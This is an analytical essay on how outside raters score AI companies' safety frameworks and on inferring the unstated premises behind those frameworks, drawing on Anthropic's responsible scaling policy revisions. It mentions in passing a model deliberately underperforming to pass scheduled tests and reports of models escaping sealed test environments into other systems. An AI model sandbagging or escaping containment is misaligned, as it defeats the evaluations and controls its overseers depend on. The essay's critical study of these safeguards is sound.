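Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. Independent researchers could fill it in as a survey, a panel could use the Delphi method and revise its grades after a workshop, or an auditor could grade with access to confidential information and staff. The auditor's grade would be much more informative, because the auditor could see whether the company was doing what it had written.

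The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. Its summer edition has 37 indicators in six domains and draws on public material, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies from A to F in each domain and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

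Anthropic scored highest overall and in five of the six domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. No company scored above C− for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. The ratings use evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The index also includes companies that SaferAI leaves out. SaferAI had nothing to score for Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) because they had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul. Cohere kept its promise to publish one but came last in SaferAI's table with 8%, and anyone who reads only that table would not learn that Mistral and Zhipu had failed to publish theirs.

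### Why Meta ranks above Google DeepMind

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind in its top three and Meta fourth.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts. The other two give credit for things such as safety research and model cards, whereas SaferAI counts only explicit commitments in the framework. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios for how a disaster might unfold and covers monitoring after release more fully, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

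This explanation is fair but incomplete, and SaferAI's published weights show how much individual criteria contribute to the gap. The criterion on stating a risk tolerance in words makes up about 2.3% of the total score. Meta scores 75% on it and Google DeepMind 10%, a difference worth about 1.5 points overall, which is more than Meta's whole lead. The criterion on halting development if safeguards fall short makes up 3.25%, and Meta's 50% against Google DeepMind's 10% adds another 1.3 points. Google DeepMind recovers most of this elsewhere, including 2.5 points for covering more of the known dangers.

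Meta's place therefore depends on the raters' decision to treat its list of outcomes as a risk tolerance. Anthropic's tolerance was also only implied, and the raters gave it 25%. If they had given Meta the same score, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead of Meta.

### How weights change the order

SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight. Someone who thinks working safeguards matter most could reasonably count risk treatment as 40% and the other three as 20% each:

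| Weights | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 25% each | (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 = 21.25 | (22 + 21 + 27 + 11) ÷ 4 = 20.25 |
| Treatment 40%, others 20% | 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) = 21.0 | 0.4 × 27 + 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 11) = 21.6 |

The two companies change places, although not a word of either framework has changed.

First place also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34.25 to 33.25 with equal weights, but OpenAI leads by 32.2 to 31.6 if risk analysis counts for 40% and the rest for 20% each.

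Some comparisons don't depend on how the four dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind on all four, so it stays ahead whatever weights a reader chooses. OpenAI also scored higher than Meta on all four, and Anthropic scored higher than Cohere on all four. Readers can trust these rankings much more than one based on a one-point gap between companies with different strengths.

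### How steady the scores are

A rater who is unsure whether a criterion is "partially addressed" or "moderately addressed" must choose between scores of 25% and 50%. On the criterion about halting development, that choice changes a company's total by 0.8 points.

The study reports some scores inconsistently. Its main results give Meta 27% for risk analysis, but an appendix table gives 30%, because the table lists Meta's commitment to halt development at 75% and the main text lists it at 50%. The same table gives Google DeepMind 18% for risk analysis instead of 21%, also because one score differs by one step. With the appendix figures, Meta stays ahead of Google DeepMind even when treatment counts for 40%, by 21.6 to 21.2. The study gives G42's internal audits 10%, 25% and 50% in different places. The team rescored some criteria when companies updated their frameworks, so the inconsistent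 scores are probably left over from earlier rounds. They still show how much one team's scores for similar text can vary.

Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might score a passage differently, but reply that they publish the passages and their reasons, so readers who disagree can substitute their own scores. This is a good answer, and the preceding calculations depended on that published material. But the team also went over the scores until its members had few disagreements left, so the final figures don't show how much they disagreed at first. The gap between two people's first scores would be the best guide to how much a one-point lead means.

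Readers of the Future of Life Institute's index can check less, because they can see the evidence and the average grade but not the individual grades, which are confidential. A C could mean that seven reviewers all thought a company mediocre, or that some graded it high and others low. A company might also object that the panel includes campaigners and people who have publicly warned of catastrophe. Such views would probably lower every company's grade but affect their ranking less.

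SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses its role wherever it matters. The result could be skewed even if nobody cheated, because a framework written with the raters' advice will naturally contain what they look for.

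The published quotations allow a partial check of the scores. G42 got 90% for external audit after committing to annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework, and to seeking expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic also sought expert advice and had roughly annual outside reviews of the same kind, but it got 75%, and the raters objected that its reviews covered procedure and not results. When they scored G42's internal audits, the raters noted that checking compliance is different from checking whether safeguards work. They seem to have been more lenient with G42 on external audit than on internal audit. The 15-point difference changes the overall score by less than 0.4 points, which is too little to explain G42's three-point lead over Meta.

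### Words, quality and conduct

SaferAI's team acknowledges two gaps between its scores and safety. The first is that the criteria measure whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. Amazon got 74% for its security measures, the highest score of any company, for nearly three pages of details such as its encryption standards. xAI got 0% for writing that it had put "appropriate" standards in place. Amazon's text is much more informative, but a reader would need a security expert with access to Amazon's systems to find out whether the measures would stop a determined thief. A company could also score well for defining a capability threshold that is set too high to catch anything.

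The second gap is between what a company writes and what it does. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The framework also promised to protect whistleblowers and possibly to survey staff about future developments. These promises earned xAI the second-highest score for risk culture, 58%, behind Anthropic. About a year later, the Future of Life Institute looked at conduct as well as text and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Changes at xAI may explain some of the difference, but a reader relying on the text alone would have formed much too favourable an impression of its culture.

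Scores can also be too low. All twelve companies got 0% on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. At the time, METR was publishing critical reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, although Anthropic kept a veto over some of them until October 2026. The veto justified a low score, but 0% gave Anthropic the same score as companies that had no outside reviews of this kind.

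Meta's ratings show why it is worth checking how a company behaves. SaferAI gave the company 0% on encouraging staff to speak up, because Meta's framework did not mention the subject. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy in another document, but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Both raters had similar concerns, but only the institute could explain what was wrong.

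Stelling and colleagues respond to the complaint that they ignore good private practice by saying that their criteria cover things companies ought to make public. Outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment they can't read. This is a convincing defence of the criteria as a way to hold companies to account. But Stelling and colleagues concede that frameworks can also help a company learn as it goes, and that flexible wording may suit this purpose. Some people argue that rigid commitments distort a company's assessment of its own risks, because staff know what an unwelcome finding would trigger. Readers who accept this argument will think some of the low scores are undeserved.

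### Whether ratings change what companies do

Raters hope that public scores will push companies to improve. Alaga and colleagues expect a "race to the top" if grades are public and people regard them as legitimate, since many AI companies want others to see them as responsible. SaferAI adds that a company can see exactly what to fix from its scores on individual criteria, and that one company's commitment undermines its rivals' claims that such a commitment is impractical.

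Stelling and colleagues offer thin evidence for the claim that companies often respond to public evaluation. They cite four works, none about AI developers. Three are about corporate reputation in general, with titles on recruitment and on naming and shaming. The fourth is a survey of contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils, evidently cited by mistake.

Companies' records since the ratings began are mixed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. But the institute links the new and fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, which are a simpler explanation than the ratings. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and the institute's reviewers accused them of moving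 the goalposts. Companies might have retreated further without the criticism, but nobody can observe that. A better test of the ratings' influence would compare how often companies adopt the improvements SaferAI suggests with how often they make similar changes it didn't suggest.

If ratings do influence companies, some of the effects may be unwelcome. A company can raise its score by adding text, which is easier than changing how it trains models. SaferAI's team recognises that some companies may make strong promises mainly for their reputations. California's SB 53 creates the opposite incentive, because a company that expects fines for breaking its own rules will prefer vague ones. In principle the two pressures work well together, since the threat of a fine makes a precise promise more believable. For now, though, a company that makes its promises more precise gains only a few percentage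 points in its rating, while increasing its risk of a fine.

### Stated premises and true ones

The six premises behind Google's rule can be set beside SaferAI's criteria. The scores are the best that any of the twelve companies achieved:

| Premise | Closest question in SaferAI's criteria | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The tracked domains cover the dangers | Does the company cover the main risks in the research literature? | 75% |
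| The tests detect the ability in time | Does it commit to a schedule for repeating its tests? | 100% |
| The safeguards suffice | Does it offer proof that its safeguards against misuse meet its own standard? | 25% |
| The safeguards are ready when needed | Does it define those safeguards in advance for every threshold? | 50% |
| The company acts when acting is costly | Does it commit to halting until its safeguards are good enough? | 50% |
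| Other developers do not undo the result | None | None |

A high score means that a company has stated something close to the premise, but it is little evidence that the premise is true. Anthropic got the 100% by promising to repeat its tests after a set time and after a set increase in the computing power behind a model. It was the only company to specify both. But a model that deliberately underperformed would pass every scheduled test, even though Anthropic had kept its promise.

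A low score is more informative. When no company scores above 25% for showing that its safeguards against misuse are good enough, readers know that the premise "the safeguards suffice" has little published support in the industry. The premise may still be true, but the companies have asked the public to take it on trust, and a critic can say so without guessing what anyone privately believes.

No criterion covers the last premise, and SaferAI deducts marks from a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. This makes sense if the aim is to judge each company by its own standard. It also means the scores can't be combined into a verdict on the industry, since one careless developer could cause a disaster however well the other eleven scored.

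SaferAI's criteria cover some problems that a short list of premises misses. In the worked pre-mortem, a warning sent to a manager who had left was the one cause that broke none of the listed premises. SaferAI asks whether a company has an established system for reporting risks to senior management and the board, and OpenAI did well on this because it sets out which reports go to its Safety Advisory Group.

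But the 65 criteria can also be incomplete, just as a company's list of dangers can. None specifically covers whether a company seals off the environments where it tests models with their protections removed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest scores in the table, both had models get out of such tests and into other organisations' systems.

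## When supplying a missing premise becomes guesswork

SaferAI's raters scored only what companies had written. A critic who wants to know whether a plan would work has to supply the premises the company left out. Several premises can often fill the same gap, and the text may give no reason to prefer one. A critic who picks one anyway and refutes it may have refuted something nobody at the company believes.

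### One gap, four premises

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would test its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI has since replaced that framework, but the passage is still useful for practice.

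A reassured reader concludes that OpenAI will catch every important new ability in time. The schedule alone doesn't establish this, even if the tests are perfectly accurate. Any of these premises would fill the gap:

- **Bare link.** If OpenAI tests on this schedule, it will catch every important new ability in time.
- **Gradual growth.** No important ability appears between one test and the next.
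- **Timely discovery.** Any important ability that appears between tests is harmless until the next one.
- **Extra tests.** Staff will notice signs of any important ability that appears between tests, and will test again before it does harm.

Different evidence would count against the premises of gradual growth and timely discovery. If a model made a sudden jump after a 1.5-fold increase in compute, the first premise would be false, but the second could still be true if OpenAI tested the model again before anyone used it.

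The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* in April 2025 as the views of its writers, Collman, Rogero and Brewer. They take OpenAI to be relying on gradual growth, and write that the apparent plan is to hope that a 1.5-fold increase can never unlock a dangerous ability. They may be right about what OpenAI's staff assumed, but the words "as often as needed" fit the premise about extra tests at least as well. Their stronger objection is that OpenAI can't know that it is testing often enough, which counts against all four premises, whichever one OpenAI had in mind.

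### The philosophers' rules

Burke (1985) points out in *Unstated Premises* that when an argument's conclusion doesn't follow, infinitely many added premises would make it follow. Philosophers mostly agree on two limits. The addition must close the gap or at least narrow it, and the conclusion must still depend at least partly on the stated premises. Adding "OpenAI always catches everything" breaks the second limit, because it would make the testing schedule irrelevant.

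Beyond that, they recommend different rules, and the rules lead to different premises for OpenAI's sentence:

| Rule | Premise a reader would add |
|---|---|
| The weakest premise that is enough | Bare link |
| The most plausible one (Robert Ennis) | Bare link, if Burke is right |
| The weakest one that somebody could test (David Hitchcock) | Timely discovery or extra tests, if the rule works as Hitchcock intended |
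| The most general of the equally plausible ones (Thomas Schwartz) | Gradual growth, widened to cover every developer's models |
| The one that the author would accept | Probably extra tests |
| Only one that the reader accepts (Burke) | None, for a reader who doubts all four |

A weaker premise here is one that claims less. Gradual growth claims the most of the four. If no important ability ever appears between tests, none can do harm before the next test, and staff have none to miss. So gradual growth, the premise Collman and colleagues chose, is the easiest to refute.

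Burke objects to the rule about plausibility because a claim is always at least as likely as any claim that guarantees it. Gradual growth would guarantee that the schedule is enough, so the bare link is at least as likely as gradual growth, and the same goes for the other two. A reader who always chooses the most plausible premise will therefore always add the bare link. This is useless because checking the bare link takes exactly as much work as checking the original argument. Hitchcock tried to exclude such premises by requiring that they be testable. Burke replies that any evidence for or against the argument is also evidence for or against the bare link, so the requirement doesn't exclude it.

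Schwartz argued that a more general premise is more likely to be the real reason behind a narrower one. But its breadth, which makes it useful to a critic, also makes it doubtful as an interpretation. Govier warns in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that it may be unfair to commit an author to a sweeping premise that is much easier to attack than what the author wrote.

The premise an author believes can also differ from the one most likely to be true. Suppose someone says that a woman must be quick-tempered because she has red hair. The premise "red-headed women are quick-tempered" would complete the argument, and it claims less than "red-headed people are quick-tempered". But the speaker is more likely to believe the broader version, since few people would hold this prejudice about women only.

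Burke recommends that readers add a missing premise only if they accept it themselves, to show why the argument works. Otherwise they should leave the gap open and criticise the step. For OpenAI's sentence, the criticism would be "OpenAI offers no reason to think that this schedule is enough", which is fairer than "OpenAI assumes that abilities never jump" and harder to rebut.

His advice is for judging whether an argument works, but critics of AI companies often have good reason to ask what the staff believe. If OpenAI's testers really assumed gradual growth, they would not be watching for jumps. Ennis's test for used assumptions is better for finding out what staff believe, because it picks the premise that best explains the wording.

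### Charity and convenient vagueness

Charitable readers choose the interpretation that makes an argument as good as possible, so that they don't refute a weak version and leave a better one unanswered. But Govier thinks that charity can go too far, since a clear and convincing reconstruction may no longer be the author's argument. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes From Reconstruction to Understanding*, also play down charity and give more weight to parsimony, which means adding as little as possible.

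A company may also choose vague wording deliberately. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards and a charitable reader assumes that means strict ones, the company gets credit for a strict promise but remains free to use weaker safeguards. SaferAI's raters avoid this by giving vague wording lower scores.

Suspicious readers also go wrong when they treat every gap as a trick. They are supplying a premise about the company's motives, often with no more evidence than the charitable reader has. Wording can be vague because nobody has decided what it should mean.

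A critic testing whether a plan could work should supply the best premises available, because a plan that fails even with them is seriously flawed. But when working out what a company has promised, the critic should credit it only with what it wrote. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst argued that what counts is what a listener can hold the speaker to, whatever the speaker had in mind. Burke thought this mattered mainly in rhetoric and academic exercises, but it matters much more for a company that California can fine for breaking its own framework.

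### How far readers agree

If competent readers usually supplied the same premise, the choice of rule would matter less. Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) had people fill in the missing premises of real arguments. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2025), in *An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding*, cite that work when they describe incomplete arguments as a major challenge for human readers as well as for software. (An enthymeme is an argument with unstated parts, and decoding means working them out.)

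Their main example is a speaker who says that Bob is often happy because he is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy, and is surrounded by people who seem to love him. They give each statement a weight between 0 and 1 for its reliability, and in their logic a conclusion gets the weight of its least reliable premise. The speaker's own conclusion has a weight of 0.7.

| Completed argument | Weights of the premises | Weight of the conclusion | Drawback |
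|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is a researcher, and researchers are often happy | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | Ignores three of the speaker's four reasons |
| Bob gives love and receives it, and this usually makes people happy | 1, 1, 0.95 | 0.95 | Supports a stronger conclusion than the speaker drew |
| Bob is wealthy but not a researcher, and wealthy people are generally happy | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | Contradicts the speaker, and "not a researcher" does no work |

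Ben-Naim and colleagues propose six criteria for comparing completed versions of an argument: whether the conclusion follows, whether its strength matches the speaker's, whether the premises are consistent, whether each one is needed, how close the result is to the original, and whether it has the right amount of detail. An overall score combines all six, so the best version can change with the weights, as the order of companies does in SaferAI's ratings.

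The criterion about strength is the most useful one for safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its tests were "designed to detect" certain abilities. A critic who adds the premise that the tests always detect them makes OpenAI's claim stronger than it was.

Language models can also supply missing premises. Al Khatib and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a model several generations old, to complete arguments with the help of a database of related claims. People rated some of the results, and the researchers trained software on those ratings to judge the rest. Ben-Naim and colleagues accept that the completions were plausible but object that nobody can easily see why the software rates one above another. Plausibility also doesn't show which premise an author held, since all four premises for OpenAI's sentence are plausible. A model is therefore useful for listing possible premises, but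 it needs evidence about the author to choose among them well.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that even insiders with full access can read the same words differently. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls confusion over the company's "ASL-3" security standard. Some people thought it required stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought it did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the looser one without some of its most demanding measures.

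A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its standard covered, a change SaferAI recorded with suspicion. Real confusion about the standard makes an innocent explanation more likely, but people who disagree about what a standard means can still settle on the convenient reading when a release is due.

### What a company's silence shows

The most ambitious claim in the MIRI essay is about things that companies did not write. Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their argument runs roughly like this:

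1. None of the companies states how much risk it would accept once its safeguards are in place, or describes a process for estimating that risk.
2. Careful engineers put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess. NASA, for example, publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.
3. The companies are continuing to develop more powerful models.
4. They must therefore be assuming that the risks they leave out are small enough to ignore.
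5. Nobody understands AI well enough to justify that assumption, so the companies' confidence is unreasonable.

SaferAI's ratings later supported the first step, since all twelve companies scored 0% for a fully numerical risk tolerance. The critics supplied the fourth step. It explains the silence, but so do several other accounts.

Legal caution may be one reason the documents omit an estimate of catastrophic risk, since anyone suing a company could quote a published figure. California's law can't explain the omission, because it came after all five documents, but companies could already have feared ordinary lawsuits. Nothing public shows how much this mattered.

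Companies hold some material back, so unpublished numbers could exist. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy (RSP), lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons for removing text from its risk reports. But the policy apparently had no fuller private version. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no "secret internal RSP" with extra footnotes to make its promises clearer.

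Thomas also described the early versions of the policy as having "huge decision-critical ambiguities". He recalled that instead of detailed rules, staff had the authors' intentions, something like case law, and a shared sense of what a reasonable decision would be. On his account, a number may be missing only because nobody had settled on one.

Collman and colleagues argue that companies have strong reasons to avoid an honest estimate of the risk, because it would alarm investors and politicians. This is plausible, but it competes with their own conclusion that the companies are overconfident, since a company that privately thinks the risk is high and avoids saying so is misleading the public without being overconfident. They concede that they "can only guess" at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, self-serving reasoning and cynicism behind the gaps.

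An earlier essay by another outside reader, *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, put it at 80%. The essay suggests they may have expected Anthropic's policy to reduce the company's own contribution to the risk while other developers stayed dangerous, or may have thought no policy could do better. Their estimates cover AI as a whole, so they don't show what either man thought of Anthropic's share. But they do make it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders were silent because they thought the danger was small.

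The word "imply" in the essay's title can be read in two ways. Anyone who treats these frameworks as an assurance of safety has to assume that the risks they leave out are small, and the companies gave little support for that assumption. The frameworks do imply confidence in this sense, and the criticism is fair whatever the staff believed. The stronger reading, that the frameworks show how confident the staff were, is a guess.

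In their essay, Collman and colleagues quote sentences from the frameworks and insert the words they think are missing in curly brackets. For example, they add "{we believe}" to Anthropic's statement that its basic safeguards are appropriate for its current models. This shows very little, because people normally believe what they assert and often leave out "we believe".

The critics make a more important addition, also in brackets, to Google DeepMind's statement that it would apply safeguards to models "reaching" a critical level. They insert "{assessed as}" before "reaching". Google can act only on its assessment, so a model that reached the level unnoticed would not get the extra safeguards. The promise therefore protects people only if the assessment is right, and the added words show where that premise belongs.

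### Checking the guesses against Anthropic's explanation

Critics rarely learn whether the premises they supplied were right. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is an exception, because the company and its staff explained why they had given up an earlier promise.

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic wrote that its scheme implied a commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its models got ahead of its safety procedures. It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened this exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own.

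In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its policy now separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections, but it has moved the stronger security needed against state-backed thieves into the industry recommendations. It will adopt those measures if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. (Anthropic then issued three more versions by the end of May.)

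The explanations reveal what the old promise had depended on, and outsiders had already suggested much of it:

| Premise behind the old promise | What people said beforehand | What Anthropic or Karnofsky wrote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would pause even if its rivals did not | The exception would override the policy in a race | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| Tests would show when a model had crossed a threshold | Tests could miss a dangerous ability | For biological risk, results showed neither that it was low nor that it was high |
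| Stricter safeguards would be feasible in time | Companies had too much faith in their ability to produce them | Some might be impossible without collective action |
| Other companies and governments would follow | Supporters of the policy openly hoped for this | Several companies did, but governments moved slowly |
| Commercial pressure would not distort the assessments | Companies had strong reasons to play down risk | Karnofsky felt enormous pressure, but does not think the company made unreasonable calls |

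Outsiders reading the text did well at finding what the promise depended on. The earlier essay on safety plans had called the wider exception a "get-out-of-RSP-free card" and argued that a company overtaken by a careless rival would have to use it. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the promise, Collman and colleagues noticed that the company had deleted a commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause.

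Critics were less accurate about how the premises would fail. Anthropic never used the exception. It rewrote the policy before the situation arose, partly because Karnofsky feared that using the exception would teach other developers to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics had also worried mainly that tests would miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. Slower studies didn't resolve the question, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

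Collman and colleagues had the weakest support for their claims about what companies believed. They thought that companies made questionable assumptions about how quickly they could produce working safeguards. But Karnofsky writes that he had thought it unachievable to protect model weights from state-backed attackers if very powerful AI came soon. He supported such goals anyway, partly because they might turn out to be achievable, and partly because he thought it good to agree on what was desirable and then "figure something out". He was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, so his doubts don't show what its staff believed, only that someone could support such a promise without being confident that the safeguards were feasible.

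An overconfident company needs better estimates, while a company that publishes goals it may be unable to reach should say that it may miss them, as Anthropic now does in its roadmap.

Anthropic and Karnofsky wrote these accounts after the event, when they had good reason to present the change as learning from experience, so the accounts are not neutral evidence about 2023. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. But the early post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another advocate of these policies, listed a higher probability of a pause among the benefits of Anthropic's policy. Hubinger had also told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear.

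The reactions mostly concerned trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted to hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, largely agrees, and adds that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" for things it may later change. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but warmed to it because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they still worry mainly that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. Chris Painter of METR feared that, without a fixed threshold to force a halt, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

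### Five tests for a supplied premise

These cases suggest some checks that a critic can make before writing "the company assumes".

A critic who supplies a missing premise should be able to point to specific wording, or a change between versions, that is easier to explain if the company relied on that premise. The authors' other writings count too, provided the critic says where the evidence comes from. Sometimes the wording rules a premise out. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI wrote that its safeguards were adequate "only if" its model scored within set limits on certain tests. Readers who conclude that a good score makes the safeguards adequate have misread "only if" as "if". Collman and colleagues give the example that a person needs a car to drive to London, but having one isn't enough if there is an ocean in the way.

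To check whether an argument needs a missing premise, the critic supposes that the premise is false and sees whether the conclusion loses its support. OpenAI's argument doesn't need the premise that abilities grow gradually, because even if they didn't, OpenAI could still catch every important ability through extra tests.

A critic who supplies a missing premise, or a reason for a document's silence, writes down at least two alternatives and looks for evidence that favors one over the others. If there is none, the critic should criticize the omission itself.

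**Ask the author.** The question should be specific enough to answer with yes or no.

Four labels are probably enough for marking each premise: stated, needed, probably used, and guess. "Needed" means the argument requires the premise, and "probably used" means the writers probably relied on it, so either label can apply without the other.

Here is how four reconstructions from this section come out:

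| Supplied premise | Anchor | Needed? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assumed in 2023 that abilities never jump between tests | Weak: it names a fixed trigger but also "as often as needed" | No | Guess |
| Google DeepMind's assessments correctly identify models that reach a critical level | Its safeguards depend on its assessments | Yes | Needed |
| AI companies believe that the risks they leave out are small | Only silence | No | Guess |
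| Anthropic's promise to pause depended on what rivals did | The exception it widened in October 2024 | Yes | Stated from October 2024, and confirmed in 2026 |

The last row shows why the critic should also give the version's date. A reader in 2023 had fairly good grounds for treating the promise as nearly unconditional, but anyone who repeated that reading in 2025 had missed a published change.

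### What a reply adds

A right of reply lets the author correct a reconstruction before or after a critic publishes it. METR gave Anthropic this chance in 2025 by listing its assumptions for the company to confirm or deny, which led Anthropic to discover a mistake of its own. Outsiders without that access can still present their readings to a company's staff in public.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter doubted that Karnofsky had been consistent, citing an earlier report in which he described delaying AI development when safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky pointed to a later passage in the same report, which said that such commitments could contain escape clauses. Habryka then wrote that because of this framing he had no complaint about Karnofsky's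 own statements, but he kept his complaint against other employees.

Hubinger replied that he had claimed only that the policy made the conditions for pausing clear, not that Anthropic would leave them unchanged. Habryka answered that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time. Their disagreement was now about the meaning of "commit" rather than whether Anthropic had kept the right to revise its policy.

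Thomas gave the most useful answer. He conceded that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the promises as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. The claim that staff had oversold the policy had until then rested largely on the recollections of the policy's critics, and his admission added support from an employee who had good reason to deny it.

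His remark about ambiguities shows that a reply can also reveal that there is no hidden premise. If a company's staff never agreed on what a phrase meant, a critic who keeps looking for its true meaning will invent one. The accurate finding is that the company had not decided, and a good question should allow for that answer.

A company's reply is still a statement by an interested party, so a denial is weak evidence if making it has no downside for the company, and an embarrassing admission is much stronger. A critic can test either against dated documents, as the commenters did with Karnofsky's report. If the company doesn't answer, the critic can publish the question and the date it was sent, but the premise is still a guess, because a failure to answer is no easier to interpret than an omission from a framework.
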